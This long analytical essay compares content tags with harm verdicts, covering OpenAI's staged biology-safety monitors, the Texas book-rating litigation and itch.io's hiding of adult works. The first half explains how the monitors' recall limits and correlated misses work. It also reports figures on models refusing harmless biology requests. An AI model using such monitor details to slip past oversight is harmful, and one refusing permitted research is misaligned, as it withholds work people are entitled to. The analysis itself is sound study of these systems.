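"Biology" is close to a neutral content tag. It applies to a student's question about photosynthesis, a question about a cat's diet and a plan for a vaccine trial. Nearly everyone who sends these messages means no harm, so the tag would be useless as a harm verdict. An operator could also use it for purposes unrelated to safety, such as counting how many people get help with biology homework.

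OpenAI screens for biology and not for history or cooking, so its choice of topic isn't neutral, but whether a text is about biology can still be a matter of fact.

The threat taxonomy, by contrast, already sorts content by danger. To place an answer under high-risk dual use, the reasoning model has to judge whether the help is "meaningfully uplifting", which means estimating how much it would add to what someone can do. For weaponization, the model has to judge whether the help has a legitimate use. Both criteria are evaluative, like "gratuitous" in the RSACi scales.

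A more factual taxonomy might record only the organism, the kind of task and the level of detail, with separate written rules for judging the danger. A government with its own list of controlled organisms could then reuse the record. However, the danger may depend on how these facts combine, and OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on the boundaries of dual-use research. Rules for every combination would be long and contested. They would also be risky to publish, and OpenAI already omits details that could help attackers from its public cards. Without published rules, outsiders can't check individual decisions the way Flemish inspectors could check a television rating.

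The newer safeguards also assess harm earlier. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, in some higher-risk uses a classifier monitors the model's activations for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If the classifier finds them, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then blocks it or lets it continue. Like the topic tag, the classifier's result takes little compute and is provisional, but it is a judgement about harm rather than a description of the topic.

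### What a cheap first stage saves

The card for ChatGPT agent gives each stage's recall (how much it catches) and precision (how many of its flags are correct).

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Sample representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

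Suppose users send a million messages, of which 50,000 concern biology (both numbers are invented). At the published rates, the topic classifier flags 48,000 of the biology messages and about 17,000 others. If a topic check costs 1 unit and a reasoning check costs 100, also invented, the bill is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 1 + 65{,}000 \times 100 = 7{,}500{,}000$$

Running the reasoning model on everything would cost 100 million units, so the first stage saves 92.5% of the computation. More generally, if the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the first stage flags a share $\varphi$ of messages, two stages are cheaper when

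$$c_1 < (1-\varphi)\,c_2$$

Using two stages saves much only when biology is a small part of the traffic. At a drug company where the classifier flagged 97% of messages as biology, two stages would use 98 units per message instead of 100.

The 17,000 mistaken flags add 1.7 million units to the total, but they needn't lead to any refusals, because the reasoning model can still clear those messages. A miss is much worse, since nothing later in the monitor can correct it. It was therefore sensible for OpenAI to set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and accept the mistaken flags.

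### The limit on recall

Let $r_1$ be the share of dangerous messages that the topic classifier passes on, and $r_2$ the share of those that the reasoning model then catches. The recall of the whole system is

$$R = r_1 r_2 \le r_1$$

In a made-up example where the topic classifier flags 96% of dangerous messages and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86 of every 100. The classifier misses 4 and the reasoning model misses about 10. Improving the reasoning model could therefore help more, but even a perfect one would leave the total at 96.

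Putting the two published recall figures into this formula would be a mistake, because they come from different test sets and the 96% is for biology messages of every kind. Dangerous messages might be easier or harder to recognise as biology than the average biology message.

The GPT-5.6 card has a more useful figure, because OpenAI tested both stages together. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples overall, 87.7% when judged on prompts and 89.7% when judged on the chatbot's answers. The reasoning model can catch only what reaches it, so the first stage must have forwarded at least 94.8% of those examples.

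Checking both the prompt and the answer gives the system two chances. If every example had included both, and the two checks had failed independently, the overall recall would have been

$$1 - (1-0.877)(1-0.897) \approx 98.7\%$$

The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the two checks often miss the same conversations.

OpenAI is less worried about a single missed answer than these figures might suggest, because its threat model assumes that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals and bans would disrupt. If the monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each dangerous message, it would catch at least one of five more than 99.9% of the time. That figure would be lower if the misses had a common cause. An account that reaches a set risk level can go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

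### The same request from a vetted researcher

Suppose two people ask for detailed help with a failed experiment on a virus, and the reasoning model classifies both answers as high-risk dual use. One person has an ordinary account, and the other works for an organisation in OpenAI's *trusted-access* programme, which gives vetted customers fewer restrictions.

| Category | Ordinary account | Vetted organisation |
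|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Answered | Answered |
| High-risk dual use | Blocked, or answered only in general terms | Answered in detail, within the approved use |
| Weaponization | Refused | Refused |

The content and its category are identical, so the difference must come from the policy layer. With $u$ for what the operator knows about the user, the rule becomes

$$y = f(c(x), u)$$

A message about a virus rarely shows why the sender wants the answer, and moderation services face the same problem of intent with slurs. An operator can partly solve it by checking whether the sender's employer does legitimate research. This is still indirect evidence of intent, since a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account would have the same credentials.

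Information about the user can also tighten the policy. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, under which it refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. This boundary can be switched on for accounts that look risky. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user. OpenAI can then hold back answers to one flagged user until the monitor has checked them, or ban that person, without cutting off the whole app.

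So one taxonomy serves at least three policies, although its categories are not neutral. This works because OpenAI wrote both the taxonomy and the policies. A company that disagreed with OpenAI about what counts as high risk couldn't reuse the categories so easily.

Relaxing the monitor doesn't help a researcher if the chatbot still refuses. A refusal learned in training is a built-in verdict, like that of a fixed-verdict classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a separate model for life scientists, which OpenAI trained further from GPT-5.5 so that it would not refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but no automated monitor blocks its answers in real time.

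Most of the checking happens before anyone asks a question. OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper research oversight and the ability to control who uses it. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. Afterwards, reviewers can consider whether an activity fits the approved purpose, and OpenAI can withdraw access. This approach relies much more on $u$ than on $c(x)$, so a mistake in vetting a customer would affect every question that customer asks.

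### Refusals of legitimate work

The monitor's precision of 64.7% means about a third of its flags on the difficult test were wrong. The rate could be quite different in ordinary use, where harmless messages are usually easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer. Suppose 50 of the 48,000 biology messages in the earlier example are dangerous, and the monitor catches 42 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless messages. It would then raise about 480 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

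Those 480 mistakes are a tiny share of a million messages, but they affect people who ask about biology. A biologist who sent 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block.

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had 16 people with biosafety-relevant PhDs try to get dangerous answers out of it. Of their 179 submissions, 25 reported needless caution in a safe conversation. The testers were mainly looking for dangerous answers, so this isn't a rate of wrongful refusal.

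The later cards measure how often the chatbot itself refuses, without the monitor:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

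GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about 30% of the harmless requests. Astra did better than both on all three tests, so a model can become safer without refusing more if its training improves. But Astra refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outside test found a larger change in the same direction. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both models with safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures count evasive answers as refusals.

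OpenAI's main reply is that it deliberately favoured recall to put safety first. It says that its policy errs on the conservative side and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. Favouring recall is reasonable given how much harm a single miss could do, but that doesn't settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the GPT-5.6 card gives the combined monitor's recall but not its precision.

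OpenAI has also tried to reduce the burden on scientists. For GPT-5.6, it added training examples in areas where earlier models had refused too much or too little. It presents trusted access as a way to support advanced research without relying only on broad restrictions. However, the biology programme accepts only organisations, while the cybersecurity equivalent also accepts individuals who verify their identity. A biologist who works alone, or whose employer hasn't applied, remains under the general policy.

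## When others act on the tags, in Texas book ratings and on itch.io

OpenAI writes its own biology categories and decides what happens to each answer, but in many systems the people who assign a label have no say in how others use it. A 2023 Texas law required booksellers to label books by sexual content and specified what schools had to do with each label. In July 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the game store itch.io used its creators' own "adult" marks to decide which works to hide from search.

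### What Texas asked of booksellers

House Bill 900, or the READER Act, applies to anyone who sells library books to Texas public schools. The Texas Education Code's *Regulation of Certain Library Material* (2023) requires sellers to find which of the books they have sold to schools are still "in active use", set aside any that relate directly to the required curriculum, and sort the rest.

| Rating | Test | What follows |
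|---|---|---|
| No rating | No sexual conduct | Nothing |
| Sexually relevant | Describes or portrays sexual conduct | Pupils need a parent's written consent to take the book out of the library, and the district reviews every two years whether to keep it |
| Sexually explicit | Does so in a "patently offensive" way | The seller may not sell the book and must recall copies in use |

The test for "sexually relevant" is close to a content tag. It uses a list of acts from the penal code, although one item, "lewd exhibition", requires a judgement. The test for "sexually explicit" is a harm verdict because it depends on whether material is "patently offensive", which the penal code defines by whether something affronts "current community standards of decency".

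To apply that test, the seller must weigh three factors: how graphic the sexual content is, whether it dominates the book or keeps recurring, and whether a reasonable person would think the book intentionally panders, titillates or shocks. The seller must also consider the full context. If $s$ means that a book portrays sexual conduct, $o$ that it does so offensively, and $k$ that it belongs to the curriculum, then

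$$\text{explicit} = s \wedge o \wedge \neg k, \qquad \text{relevant} = s \wedge \neg o \wedge \neg k$$

A seller therefore can't give even the milder rating without first deciding that the book isn't offensive.

A war novel might include one page about a married couple having sex. One bookshop could consider the page brief and tender and rate the novel sexually relevant. Another could think the author included it to shock, rate the novel sexually explicit and recall it, even though both shops agree about what is on the page. Such conflicts would be likely because the law makes each seller rate the same novel separately.

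Sellers had to send their lists to the Texas Education Agency by April 2024 and update them every September. The agency would publish the lists and could tell a seller to change a rating. A seller that didn't comply within 60 days would go on a public list, and no public school could then buy any library books from it.

Blue Willow, a Houston bookshop, estimated that rating books would cost $200 to $1,000 each, for a total of $4 million to $500 million for books it had already sold. The higher total implies at least 500,000 ratings, which is hard to believe for a shop with annual sales of just over $1 million. But even the lower total is almost four times those sales.

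### A nutrition label or an opinion

Blue Willow sued in July 2023, along with another bookshop and four organisations representing the book trade, authors and comics. Judge Alan Albright blocked the ratings the day before the law was due to take effect, and Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

The First Amendment generally stops American governments from forcing people to say things. One exception lets a government require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their goods. Texas argued that its ratings were like nutrition labels because they described a book's contents, not its suitability for children.

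Willett (2024) rejected this argument for a three-judge panel in *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong*. He held that the ratings were "neither factual nor uncontroversial", because a seller had to balance many factors that depended on community standards. He also rejected Texas's argument that the ratings were the government's own speech, because the agency would publish them under each seller's name, so the public would attribute them to the seller. He distinguished the ratings from film and game ratings, which are voluntary in the United States, and from tobacco warnings, which the government writes.

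This reasoning fits "sexually explicit" better than "sexually relevant". The law requires the three-factor analysis only for the explicit rating, but Willett treated the two ratings together. That is fair for this law, since a seller has to rule out "sexually explicit" before rating a book "sexually relevant". But his reasoning doesn't settle what would happen if a state asked only whether a book describes sexual intercourse, since that label would be much closer to a nutrition label.

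A neutral definition helps a compelled label in court, but even a factual label could fail because it is controversial. Willett cites a Supreme Court case about compelled notices that told people about state services, including abortion. Such a notice can be accurate and still concern a subject on which people strongly disagree. A required "gay character" tag might meet the same objection, even if every reader would assign it to the same books.

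### The state as a customer

In April 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against giving Texas a rehearing before the full court (*Book People, Incorporated v. Wong*, 2024). Judge James Ho dissented, joined by four others. He argued that Texas was acting as a customer. A shopper may ask a merchant questions before buying and go elsewhere if the merchant declines to answer, so on this view nobody has forced the merchant to speak.

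The comparison has some force, because a school can reasonably ask whether a novel contains a sex scene, and the publisher may be able to answer easily. But the Texas law also let the agency rewrite a seller's rating and publish the new version under the seller's name. A shopper doesn't normally do that to a merchant, and Ho's dissent doesn't discuss it. A seller that rejected even one corrected rating would also lose all its library sales to public schools, not just sales of the disputed book.

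When the case returned to Albright, he rejected the customer argument and permanently blocked the rating requirements in *Book People v. Wong* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. He counted sixteen steps in rating a book and found several of them too vague to follow. Even the agency's representative couldn't clearly explain what "active use" meant or which community's standards applied. The law also left out the part of the usual obscenity test that asks whether a work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Sellers had to consider "full context", but they had no guidance on how much literary merit should count.

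Albright also found that the ratings were a prior restraint, meaning they stopped distribution before any court had ruled on the book. A seller on the agency's public list could ask to be removed, but only after accepting the agency's rating, and it had no independent body to appeal to. By comparison, a Dutch distributor that disputes a Kijkwijzer correction at least goes before a complaints committee.

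Texas appealed again two days later, according to the Authors Guild (2025), one of the plaintiffs. Birle (2026) reports in *Fifth Circuit grills Texas over free-speech concerns with school book sexual rating* that Fifth Circuit judges questioned the state's lawyers about free speech in December 2026. The customer argument may matter more this time. In 2024 the panel declined to consider a related claim, that Texas may choose how to spend public money on books, because the state had raised it too late.

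### What the compelled-speech argument leaves untouched

Albright accepted that Texas has a strong interest in what children read at school, and wrote that the state could rate the books itself. Booksellers would then not have to rate anything, but a reviewer could still call the war novel explicit and a school could still remove it. The compelled-speech argument protects the person who would have to write the label much more than it protects the author or the pupils who want to read the book.

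The injunction also left in place some rules that depend on the labels it blocked. Texas's library standards still bar schools from holding books that a seller has rated sexually explicit. Since sellers don't have to rate books, that rule has little effect, although the standards also prohibit other material, such as "pervasively vulgar" books.

The terms can also remain in law after the rating system is struck down. Albright left the definition of "sexually explicit material" in force, even though the plaintiffs pointed out that a later bill, HB 183, used the same term. That bill would let parents ask the state to review books they thought fitted the description, and Albright saw no compelled speech in it because parents would be making the complaints. Texas did pass another law in 2025, Senate Bill 13. Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposes such restrictions, describes it in *Judge Strikes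 Down Texas Book-Rating Law, but Censorship Battles in Schools Persist* as a move from sellers' ratings to local oversight, with advisory councils dominated by parents.

A published label can also affect a book in places the law doesn't reach. Jeff Trexler of the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, another plaintiff, told Publishers Weekly, in *Federal Judge Orders Permanent Injunction Against Texas Book Ratings Law* (2025), that describing books as sexually explicit "affects the distribution and perception of those books". He warned that the law would cover graphic novels and manga. The agency would have published a list compiled by booksellers on its website, and anyone who wanted to challenge books elsewhere could have used it.

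### How itch.io's adult mark became a filter for payments

Independent creators use itch.io to distribute games, comics and other work. The store asked them to mark adult content so that visitors could choose whether to see it. No government required this. The mark kept explicit pictures away from people who didn't want them and helped other people find them.

In April 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, protested against *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. The game left Steam, the largest PC games store, and itch.io that month. In July the group published an open letter asking payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to stop processing payments for stores that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said that such games normalised violence against women, and that it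 had turned to the payment companies because Steam had ignored its complaints.

Steam then added a rule against content that breaks the standards of payment companies and banks, and removed some games. Itch.io went further, announcing on 24 July that it had taken all adult works out of its search and browsing pages while it reviewed them. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the store had to act urgently to keep its ability to take payments and couldn't warn creators first. At the end of the month, itch.io began to restore free adult works but kept paid ones hidden while it looked for companies willing to process the payments.

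| Stage | Which works |
|---|---|
| Collective Shout's request | Games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse |
| Itch.io's first action | Everything marked adult |
| After free works began to return | Works marked adult that cost money |

Neither of itch.io's criteria matched the complaint. The adult mark covered pornography, romances with a single sex scene, and serious work on difficult subjects. One of the hidden games was *Consume Me*, an award-winning game about dieting and disordered eating. Creators objected that they had lost sales without notice, even though their work was legal and followed the store's rules. Some also feared that queer work would suffer most, because people often treat it as adult even when it isn't explicit.

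Collective Shout replied that it had never asked for the removal of all adult content and that itch.io had made that choice. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, answered that banks and payment processors had relayed Mastercard's concerns, citing a rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Stripe, one of itch.io's processors, told the store that its banking partners prevented it from supporting sexually explicit content.

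These statements can all be true, and together they leave a creator with nobody to appeal to. The campaigners named some themes, the card company had a general rule, the processors interpreted it, and the store applied a tag that none of them had written. Critics of web labels described this danger in the 1990s, but with a government in the role that a private payment chain played here.

### Whether the store would have done worse without the tag

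Because works were already marked as adult, itch.io could act quickly. Without the mark, staff would have had to search descriptions for keywords or open works one by one, which would have given some creators time to object or move their sales elsewhere.

Itch.io's defenders can reply that a store about to lose its payments would have acted even without the mark, and perhaps more crudely. It could have suspended all sales, including those of children's games, whereas the mark limited the damage to one part of the catalogue. This is plausible. Steam did manage to remove games individually, but it is a far larger company that reviews games before it sells them, so itch.io couldn't easily have copied it.

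A more precise tag might have helped more than no tag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 works carry the adult mark and 200 of them have a theme on Collective Shout's list. Hiding everything marked adult also hides 9,800 works that nobody complained about. If creators had also tagged themes, and those tags caught 90% of the 200, itch.io could have hidden 180 works and missed 20.

Itch.io considered its creators' tags too unreliable for a targeted approach. It might not have accepted even 20 misses, because under the earlier formula, the threshold falls as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. Itch.io might have lost payments for the whole store over a miss, while most of the harm from a false alarm fell on the creator of the hidden work. A store that counts mainly its own losses will set a very low threshold, however good its tags are. Better tags would have narrowed the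 action only if the payment companies had agreed to tolerate some mistakes.

Precise tags also carry a risk. A "sexual violence" tag would apply both to a game meant to make players enjoy rape and to a survivor's account of being raped. Anyone who wanted to suppress the subject could use the tag to find both, though a reader who had been assaulted could also use it to avoid them.

Itch.io planned to make creators of adult works confirm that their content complied with their payment processors' policies. Like the Texas booksellers, these creators would have to apply someone else's standard to their work or lose a market. The booksellers' successful First Amendment argument wouldn't help them, because the amendment restrains governments, not private stores. The requirement would also give creators a new reason not to mark a work as adult when they're unsure whether a single sex scene makes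 it so. Visitors who rely on the mark would then see things they had chosen to avoid.
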